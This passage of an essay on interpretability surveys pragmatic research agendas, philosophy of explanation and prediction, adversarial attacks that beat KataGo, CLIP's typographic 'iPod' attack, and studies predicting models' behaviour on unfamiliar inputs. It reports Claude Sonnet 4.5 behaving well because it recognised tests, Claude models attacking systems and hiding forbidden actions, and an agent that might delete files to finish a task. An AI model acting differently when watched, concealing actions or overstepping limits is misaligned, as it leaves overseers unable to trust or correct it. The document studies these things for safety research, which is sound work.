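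Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on what to count. Whether networks put unrelated features together because they lack room is a question of fact, and Cammarata has strong evidence about one image model and weaker evidence about language models. Potts's objection is about whether readable parts make the whole easier to explain. They probably do to some extent, since researchers with readable neurons can trace a circuit without first training a second network and worrying about what it missed. But the number of neurons involved in each token suggests that most of what needs explaining is how neurons combine. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations matter, and that some readers have taken the essay's claims too far.

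One practical test of labelled neurons is whether they help anyone predict what a model will do. The Goodfire paper reports that its automatic descriptions predict when neurons fire. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that it matters which texts these predictions were tested on, and suggests trying gibberish, attempts to trick the model, and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. The proposed standard is that an explanation should help us predict the model's behaviour better than we could by reading the prompt.

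### What the laboratories now aim for

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that AI's makers don't understand their own creations. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him as calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Anthropic's interpretability team was then still working mainly towards a full understanding of its models' mechanisms. Two large laboratories have since moved away from that aim.

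Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, partly out of disappointment. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced activations, but later concluded that it had learned little from the accuracy scores because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers knew what they wanted to find.

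The team also lists obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, including superposition and self-repair. In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one, so the removal doesn't reveal what that part normally does. Models have also become harder to explain because they now reason in long chains, use outside tools and choose many of their words at random.

The most persuasive reason to aim for partial understanding is how much it achieved when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. In the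 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to this result.

DeepMind's team now picks a practical goal, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and measures its progress on a task it can do with today's models. The task can still be about understanding, for example finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving its user. The team calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants people to judge it by what it lets them do.

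Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently.

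Some critics think the ambitious goal was never sensible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and argues that nobody should expect to compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If that were possible, the model itself could probably be much smaller. This is a good argument against a short explanation of the whole model, but engineers understand large computer programs piece by piece, even though few could explain one in a paragraph. The Alignment Research Center avoids the problem by looking for explanations that only an algorithm has to read.

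There is still a case for pursuing full understanding. If Cammarata is right about superposition, one of the obstacles DeepMind's team listed is much smaller than they thought. The labour may also matter less now that AI agents can run many of the experiments. DeepMind's team mentions investigations so routine that agents carry them out, and Cammarata expects agents to test explanations of neurons and circuits on a large scale.

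The best reason to keep the goal is that partial methods mostly help researchers answer questions they have already thought to ask. Anthropic's researchers could subtract Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested because they suspected it was distorting the results. They removed only part of it, so the 8% may not be the true rate. The method doesn't show how much awareness remained, or whether the model had other reasons, which nobody had thought to remove, for behaving well in tests.

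## Whether understanding must reduce surprise: the argument and its objections

Even a partial understanding of a model would be valuable if it meant that the model surprised us less. It seems obvious that it should, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Someone who understands a model can correctly predict what it will do under given conditions.
2. The behaviours that would otherwise surprise them depend on parts of the model that they understand.
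3. They can work out the predictions before the behaviours occur.
4. They think of working out those predictions.

If all four premises hold, this person will assign high probabilities to what the model actually does, so their average surprisal will be lower than it would be without the understanding. All four hold for the nine-weight network on the pair 5, 0, since a reader who knows about the flattening can work out in a minute that the output will be about one half. With a larger model, any of the premises can fail.

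### Explaining without predicting

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. If an explanation is an argument from laws and particular facts to an event, then anyone who had the argument beforehand could have used it to predict the event. On this view, explanation and prediction differ only in whether we already know the event happened.

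Hempel illustrated this with a puzzle about pumps, which can't raise water more than about 34 feet. Evangelista Torricelli's explanation was that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the same air should support a column of mercury about 2.4 feet high. Torricelli's experiment confirmed this. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above it, and Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law found that it was. So an explanation of pumps predicted the results of experiments that nobody had yet done.

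From 1958 the philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the idea that every explanation could have served as a prediction. The disease paresis, for example, develops only in people with syphilis, and in only a small percentage of them. Scriven argued that we can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier syphilis, even though we would have predicted that the patient wouldn't develop it. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won the Irish sweepstakes. A full explanation would include whatever made the patient susceptible, and a doctor who knew that could have predicted the disease.

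Another of Scriven's examples is harder to dismiss. A man kills his unfaithful wife, and we explain the murder by his intense jealousy. We may have known that he was jealous, but our only evidence that he was jealous enough to kill is that he did. Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing" and pointed out that we could have predicted the murder if we had known beforehand how jealous he was. This saves Hempel's thesis, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to be surprised less often, because they would have needed to know that before the murder.

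Explanations of a chatbot's mistakes can have the same weakness. Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions, and investigators conclude that its tendency to help outweighed its tendency to refuse. If the incident is their only evidence of which tendency was stronger, nobody could have used this explanation to predict it. But unlike people investigating a murder, they can run the model again on other requests. If they find out which requests shift the balance, they can use the explanation to predict later incidents.

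Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, proposes treating explanation as a tool that helps us generate new predictions, without reviving the claim that explanation and prediction share a structure. This proposal is a more defensible basis for the first premise. It also turns the premise into a claim about what explanations usually do, so a particular explanation of a model may still be useless for prediction.

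### Predicting without explaining

Hempel was less sure of the converse, that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. Small white spots inside the cheeks are an early symptom of measles, so a doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots don't explain the fever.

Scaling laws are a similar case in AI. These formulas relate a model's loss to its number of adjustable weights and the amount of data and computing used to train it. Developers fit a curve to the results of small models and extend it to a large one. Suppose the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and a thousand times as much multiplies it by about 0.71. A developer could use this formula to forecast a model's loss before training it, without knowing what the model will compute or why the exponent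 is −0.05.

A scaling law forecasts only a model's average error. Two models with the same loss may differ in whether they can do long division or will lie to a user, and the curve doesn't show these differences. Like a track record, a scaling law can make one aspect of a model less surprising without helping anyone understand the model.

### The part that an explanation leaves out

Someone who understands 99% of a model's behaviour will probably avoid fewer than 99% of the surprises, because people are surprised where their expectations are wrong, and that is most likely to happen in the part they haven't understood. A mechanism they do understand may also play a different role on unfamiliar inputs. The problem is worse if an opponent is searching for the model's weaknesses.

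The best-documented example is KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The network alone can compete with top professionals, and with a few thousand visits per move KataGo is much stronger than any human.

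KataGo learned by playing against itself, and there was a reasonable argument that this should leave no glaring weaknesses. If one side finds a weakness, it starts winning, and training then corrects the weakness. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversary programs solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversaries could run positions through KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

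Another adversary, trained against the version with the new rule, lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded and captured the ring.

| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo used the rule against passing in only the first two rows, but it made little difference. Without the rule, the adversary still won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

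The adversary is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs. Its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

In the games it lost, KataGo's network typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. For an observer who shared that estimate, the loss would have carried more than 6.6 bits of surprisal.

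Wang and colleagues later found a clue to the mechanism. They compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few groups in the 26th differed strongly. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same groups. The researchers could make this comparison only because they already knew which positions caused trouble, so their explanation, like the jealous husband's, came after the event.

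### Defences that worked on the last attack

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the weakness could be removed once it was known. KataGo's developer was already starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. They tested each defence against newly trained adversaries.

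| Version of KataGo | New attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised on ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the adversary of the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

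The defences worked against attacks KataGo had already seen. After training on ring positions, it never lost to the original adversary, and in the alternating training it quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games. But it didn't learn to handle rings in general. The separately trained adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the version it beat. Human players see only minor differences between the attacks and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

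The researchers also tested whether the design of KataGo's network explained the weakness. The network combines information from small patches of the board, which might make a ring hard to recognise. They trained a professional-level Go program with a different design, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the positions where its way of judging a group's safety fails.

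If they are right, the argument that self-play removes weaknesses left out the part that failed. Nobody had a detailed account of how KataGo's network evaluates whether a group is safe. Such an account might have revealed the problem, so this case doesn't show that a better explanation would also have failed.

Even a rough description of the weakness was useful. A person who knew about rings could have forecast that the next version of KataGo would probably lose to another ring attack, and would usually have been right. But they would not have foreseen the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

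### Predictions that come too late

We can understand a system completely and still be unable to predict its behavior for long. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²), so an uncertainty the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Knowing the laws of motion isn't enough to predict the ball's position by then, because nobody can measure its starting position precisely enough.

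A neural network on a computer doesn't have this problem, since we can copy its weights and input exactly. But the problem returns when the input depends on the outside world. If an AI agent spends an hour browsing the web, a slightly different headline may change its next search, which changes the pages it reads and everything it does afterwards. To predict its behavior, even someone who understood the agent perfectly would need to know what those pages will contain.

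Another obstacle is that some computations may have no shortcut. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that we can't predict some programs' complex behaviour without running them. This matters little when we know a model's input, because we can run a copy, but it matters when we want to know how the model will behave on millions of inputs we don't have yet.

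Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it has a particular non-trivial behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that works for one particular program. A network that computes a single output always stops after a fixed number of steps, so we can determine what it does on any one input.

*What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (Edge, 2011) includes the argument that most processes are unpredictable because there are too few shortcuts for them all. A similar counting argument applies to short descriptions. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to answer 20 yes-or-no questions, but only 1,023 descriptions shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand sets of answers can be described in less than half their 20-bit length. But training selects networks that do well on highly structured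 data, so they are more likely to have shortcuts than networks picked at random from all possible ones.

Some processes are also easier to predict in outline than in detail. Yampolskiy describes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some computations with no shortcut at the level of individual steps can be predicted at a coarser level. An observer may therefore have to choose a level of detail at which prediction is possible, then check whether the surprises they care about occur at that level.

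### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) that when we play a game against a stronger player, we can't predict exactly where they will move, but can predict that we will lose. Suppose a chess beginner gives the same probability to each of 30 legal moves the opponent could make on each turn. Every move then has a surprisal of 4.9 bits, which adds up to 196 bits over 40 moves. If the beginner is 99% sure of losing, the loss has a surprisal of only 0.01 bits.

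Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, have to be unpredictable. If we always knew where Deep Blue would move, we could play at least as well by making those moves ourselves. Yampolskiy presents a similar argument as a proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of an AI smarter than any person.

This argument is too strong as stated. A reader of the Arbital page pointed out that we could in principle predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper. That would take far too long, so the argument concerns what people can predict in time and without a machine's help. It also rules out only perfect prediction. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) describes a statistical model that uses information about the player's skill to set odds on each legal move, much as a bookmaker does for horses. Yampolskiy accepts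 that such better-than-random forecasts are possible.

We can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict the destination, because they know that the friend wants to get them there and can find the way. The unpredictability of the turns doesn't help the visitor make this prediction. One reader of the 2008 post commented that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, and in that case we can be confident of winning.

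So forecasting a system's results depends on knowing its goal and its competence, and we can be wrong about either. KataGo's goal was what everyone thought, and so was its skill, by every ordinary measure. People would still have predicted the wrong winner, because they assumed that a player who beats professionals also beats a player who loses to amateurs. With a language model, the goal is also in doubt. If the friend is driving somewhere else, a visitor who doesn't know the streets will notice later than one who does.

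Only some surprises matter. Nobody needs to predict each line of code that an AI agent writes, as long as the program works. But some steps do harm even if the result is what we expected. The friend might reach the airport on time by driving through red lights, and an agent might finish its program by deleting files that were in the way. We would only need to know that the agent's actions will stay within certain limits, not which actions it will take.

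Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the related example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine every move the program might make, but knows that it won't knock over the board. The novice can know this from what the program is connected to, without understanding how it chooses its moves. It is much harder to rule out actions in this way for an agent that can send email and run commands on a computer.

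### Questions nobody asks

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games. Anyone could have tried to trap it in a ring without special knowledge, but people hadn't thought of it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did.

Someone who understands a model's mechanism can have the same problem, because they still have to choose which consequences to work out. Suppose a chatbot's answer may depend on 20 features of a request, such as its language or whether it mentions a child. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 1,048,576 combinations. An expert who could predict the answer for any combination in one minute would need about two years of uninterrupted work to predict them all. The expert will instead check the combinations that seem worrying, and the surprises will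 come from the others. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on insecure code may never ask whether it will also become harmful in unrelated conversations.

We can use automatic searches to explore some of these questions. The adversary found the ring strategy without anyone suggesting it, and Wang and colleagues recommend such methods for finding hidden weaknesses. But searches can also miss weaknesses. In the nine rounds of alternating training, some adversaries got stuck and did poorly, which made the corresponding versions of KataGo look safer than they were. A later adversary could beat them all. To find a wider variety of attacks, Tseng and colleagues started some searches from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring strategy, and one of these searches found the gift attack.

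### Sharper expectations

Understanding a model better can increase an observer's surprise at some of its outputs, even when it reduces their surprise on average. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of requests. An observer who knows only this has an average surprisal of 0.47 bits per request. They then learn that the chatbot refuses half of all medical requests, which make up a fifth of the total, and never refuses anything else. For medical requests, their average surprisal rises to 1 bit, because they now know that a refusal is as likely as an answer. For other requests it falls to zero, so the overall average drops to 0.2 bits.

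More generally, if an observer's probabilities are correct, learning more can't raise their average surprisal over everything they might have learned, though it may raise their surprisal in particular cases.

The guarantee disappears if the observer's new beliefs are wrong or too confident. Someone who is 99% sure of every yes-or-no answer must be right more than about 85% of the time to have a lower average surprisal than someone who always says 50%. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes this kind of problem in an expanded version of the chess model. The expanded version fitted the data 5 to 50 times more sharply, but it gave probabilities close to zero to some moves that players had made. A move with a predicted probability of one in a million has a surprisal of 20 bits when someone plays it.

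Higher surprise can also be useful. A spectator who knows nothing about Go won't find it strange that KataGo loses a ring of stones, but a professional will notice at once that something is wrong. Delacroix similarly argues that habits can prevent surprise but also make it possible, since without them we would be "perpetually clueless". An engineer who understands a model may therefore report more surprising behaviours than a casual user because the engineer recognises them as odd. To find out whether understanding has helped, we have to compare people's forecasts of the same behaviours rather than count how often each person is surprised.

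The original argument does not show that understanding must reduce surprise, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Understanding part of a model lowers a person's average surprise about the behaviours that depend on that part, as long as the understanding is correct for the inputs in question and the person thinks to make the relevant predictions in time. It can make the model's results and the limits of its behaviour less surprising even when the individual steps remain unpredictable. It gives much less protection against rare and serious failures, which may come from a part that nobody has understood or involve a behaviour that nobody thought to predict.

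## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from a model's internals

Developers can inspect a model only on the inputs they have, but the worst surprises tend to come from other inputs. It would help if they could predict a model's behaviour on new inputs from its activations on familiar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is possible by training 270 small transformers on a task that two different rules could solve. They then tried to predict which rule each model would follow on inputs where the rules disagreed.

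### Two rules for brackets

Each model read a string of up to 40 round brackets and labelled it true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as we read from left to right.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where the models met such strings |
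|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | True | True | Training |
|)) | False | False | Training |
|)( | True | False | Only in the final test |

The training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could label them all correctly with either rule. The models differed in number of layers (one to three), width, random seed, and how strongly training penalised large weights. Each model correctly labelled at least 99% of new strings of the kind used in training.

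Sixty-six models accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the new strings, but only three of those 28 rejected them all, so most of the "nesting" models followed the nesting rule only approximately.

Eighteen models instead accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it if it began with a closing one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit that was useful early in training, and that the models learned to override it only on familiar strings. All 18 had one layer and were trained without a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty tends to remove unused circuits. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through a similar phase during training. An observer who had considered only the two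 intended rules would have given the 18 models' behaviour almost no probability.

### Predicting the rule from attention

A transformer layer has several attention heads. At each position in a string, a head gives every earlier position a weight that determines how much information it takes from that position. Li and colleagues looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer.

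The researchers called a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In the string `()))`, the third and fourth positions are violations. If a head gives the four positions weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45, any cutoff between 0.10 and 0.40 separates the violations from the rest, so the head tracks violations on this string. A head that gives all the violations lower weights than the rest also tracks them. The researchers called a head "hierarchical" if it tracked violations on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions.

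Only the nesting rule depends on violations, so a natural guess was that a model with a hierarchical head would follow it. Of the two- and three-layer models that had a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. Of all the two- and three-layer models that rejected more than half, about a third had no such head, perhaps because a model can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned nesting, but the test for these heads gave no indication of the first-symbol rule.

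Lee and colleagues include successful prediction among their standards for interpretability, and they rated attention patterns as failing that standard. This experiment is a counterexample. But a forecaster may not need to look inside a model if simpler information works as well, so Li and colleagues compared several predictors on held-out models. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, so guessing would score 0.5.

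| Information used | Held-out models with familiar training settings | Held-out models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Fifteen general statistics about its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight penalty only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had seen how similar models turned out could predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs better from its training settings than from its internals. That advantage disappeared for settings nobody had tried, while evidence from the internals was still useful.

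The middle row casts doubt on whether the predictions succeeded because of understanding. The statistics in that row, such as how much weight falls near the end of the string, make no reference to nesting, yet they predicted the rule at least as well as the head that researchers could interpret. The interpretation still has one advantage, because researchers can use it to decide what to predict before they have seen any model's behaviour on new strings. The statistics can't be used until someone has fitted them to models whose behaviour is already known.

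### Forming questions

The second setting used 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. For example, a model had to turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were always the same word in training, but different words in the new sentences. The main-clause rule turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule turns it into "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

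Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had at least one such head. The reported accuracy figures imply that about 45 of these 59 favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20.

The difference is real but modest, since about two-thirds of all the models favoured this rule anyway. For an observer who knew only the overall rate, learning whether a model had the head would lower average surprisal from about 0.91 to 0.84 bits per model. One reason may be that the test can't distinguish the two rules. In familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass too.

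### Removing heads that predict a behaviour

If hierarchical heads produce nesting behaviour as well as predicting it, ablating them should reduce it. Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The result depended on which of two types of hierarchical head a model had.

Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise favour the other positions. Ablation made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but made models with sign-matching heads follow it more. The presence of sign-matching heads was a sign that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads interfered with it. Ablating heads one at a time had the same effects, but smaller.

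This comparison sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster wouldn't know. The sorting matters because 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating heads of either type tended to reduce nesting. So there is good evidence that a predictive head can oppose the behaviour it predicts, but the evidence is weaker for heads that someone could have identified in advance.

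In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads seem neither to promote nor to suppress the main-clause rule. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket models as "a proof of existence", not a general result.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The correlation may be weak partly because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much. They think the models may also have backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar strings but fail on new ones. Either way, researchers who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns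 hardly mattered.

Larger models have similar problems. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers identified from chat conversations but that did not generalize to ordinary web text in the same model.

### Does the explanation have to be true?

Li and colleagues draw an instrumentalist conclusion. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalists hold that theories only need to predict what we observe, whereas realists hold that successful theories describe things that really exist, such as quarks. For an instrumentalist, "this model represents nesting" is a good hypothesis if it predicts the model's behaviour, even if the head that suggested it doesn't carry out the rule. Geneticists work this way when they link red hair to painkiller tolerance without first showing how one leads to the other.

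A realist can reply that the attention head predicts the behaviour without causing it, just as white spots inside the cheeks predict a measles rash. The spots are informative because measles causes both the spots and the rash. Similarly, learning to nest presumably produces both the head and the behaviour. Li and colleagues come close to accepting this when they describe attention patterns as traces left by the algorithm, which implies that the algorithm exists.

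A symptom is also reliable only where its usual cause is present. Li and colleagues established their symptom with hundreds of models trained on the same task, and it became less reliable when the training settings changed. The developer of a large language model has far fewer than 270 comparable models whose behaviour on new inputs is already known. And removing a model's sign-matching heads to stop it from nesting would make it nest more.

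Sometimes a true account of what a network computes is enough to predict its failure. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that a model generalises beyond its training data only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. One example is a common kind of network that can only join straight lines together. If we train it on x² for x from −1 to 4, it can fit the curve closely there, but beyond the data it extends its last line forever. If that line reaches 16 at x = 4 with a slope of 7, the network will output 58 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. We can work this out without running the network at 10 or having a population of similar networks.

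I think the realist argument is stronger for a single model, and the instrumentalist argument is stronger for a large family of similar models. Neither argument justifies discarding a predictive pattern just because it fails an ablation test on familiar inputs.

### Causes and errors

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) provides the best experimental support for the realist side. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer correctly after a change to the input that shouldn't matter, such as a different currency or a few typos. They used five tasks and ten such changes.

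In one task, the model must decide whether an item's cost lies between two prices. The researchers used a version of the swap test described earlier to find the activations that hold the intermediate results, such as whether the cost is above the lower price. They then use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model will answer an unfamiliar question correctly, such as one in lira. They copy the activations for that comparison from the lira question into the model's runs on several familiar questions. If those runs then give the answers that the algorithm implies, the model has probably made the comparison properly, and they predict that its answer in lira is right.

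The alternatives were the model's own confidence and simple classifiers, called probes, trained to recognise correct answers from the activations. The table uses the same kind of score as before, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the second task, the model has to work out which of two people received something.

| Predictor | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, another language |
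|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first words | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe of activations with no role in the algorithm | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Probe of activations at the end of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Probe of activations that hold a key variable | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

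The probe at the end of the prompt was better than counterfactual simulation on familiar price questions, but little better than guessing once the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and it improved the average score by about 14% over earlier methods. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that only features a model actually uses can reliably predict its behaviour.

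Their own data complicate the explanation, because some early activations strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes these activations correctly even when it later makes a mistake. So a causal role isn't enough to make a feature a good predictor. Someone also has to propose the algorithm before the method can be used. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, where the researchers understood little beyond the format, the method predicted errors no better than the model's confidence did.

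The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested different kinds of prediction, made at different times. Li and colleagues predicted a model's general rule before it had seen any new string. Huang and colleagues predicted whether individual answers were correct, and had to run the model on each new question first. Their method could be used to flag an answer as probably wrong, but not to identify in advance which kinds of question will cause trouble.

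### A label on an apple

Researchers have occasionally used what they found inside a model to predict how it would behave on an unfamiliar kind of question or image. The best-known case involves CLIP, an OpenAI system from 2021 that scores how well an image matches a caption. It can classify a photograph by choosing the best-matching name from a list.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found many neurons in CLIP that respond to an idea in several forms, as they report in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One responds to spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and, according to OpenAI, to a row of dollar signs. If activity in this second neuron raises the probability of the label "piggy bank", then writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog should make CLIP more likely to label the dog a piggy bank.

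According to the paper's list of contributions, the team first discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Alec Radford then proposed trying to fool it with text, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that this worked. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label taped to it as an iPod, with near certainty. The researchers also added text to 1,000 ordinary images, covering 7% to 8% of the pixels.

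| Text added | CLIP's intended mistake | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The neurons were more useful for some of these attacks than others. Studying them led the team to "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs, none of which is the name of the category it triggers. The team found "shark" and "iPod" by automatically trying category names, which anyone could have done after noticing that CLIP can read.

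It is also debatable how serious this mistake is. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah points out that CLIP had to pick one name for a picture that contained both an apple and the word "iPod", so it may well have represented both. Better-worded captions greatly reduced the errors. Even so, a user who expected the system to name the object would have been surprised.

The weakness persisted after researchers predicted it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average. The test used photographs from *SCAM* (2025) that contain misleading handwritten labels. Researchers have since traced the problem to particular attention heads, which *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses as a defence. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) aims to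 do this with less harm to the model's other abilities.

Someone who relied on the catalogue of neurons wouldn't have expected all of CLIP's abilities. The model can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron or a combination of neurons that explained this.

### An illusion for a language model

A more recent prediction came from a more detailed account of a mechanism. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. After a space, "tin" brings the total to 46 and fits, but "aluminum" brings it to 51 and doesn't. The model has no view of the page, so it has to count characters, compare the count with the width of earlier lines,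 and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

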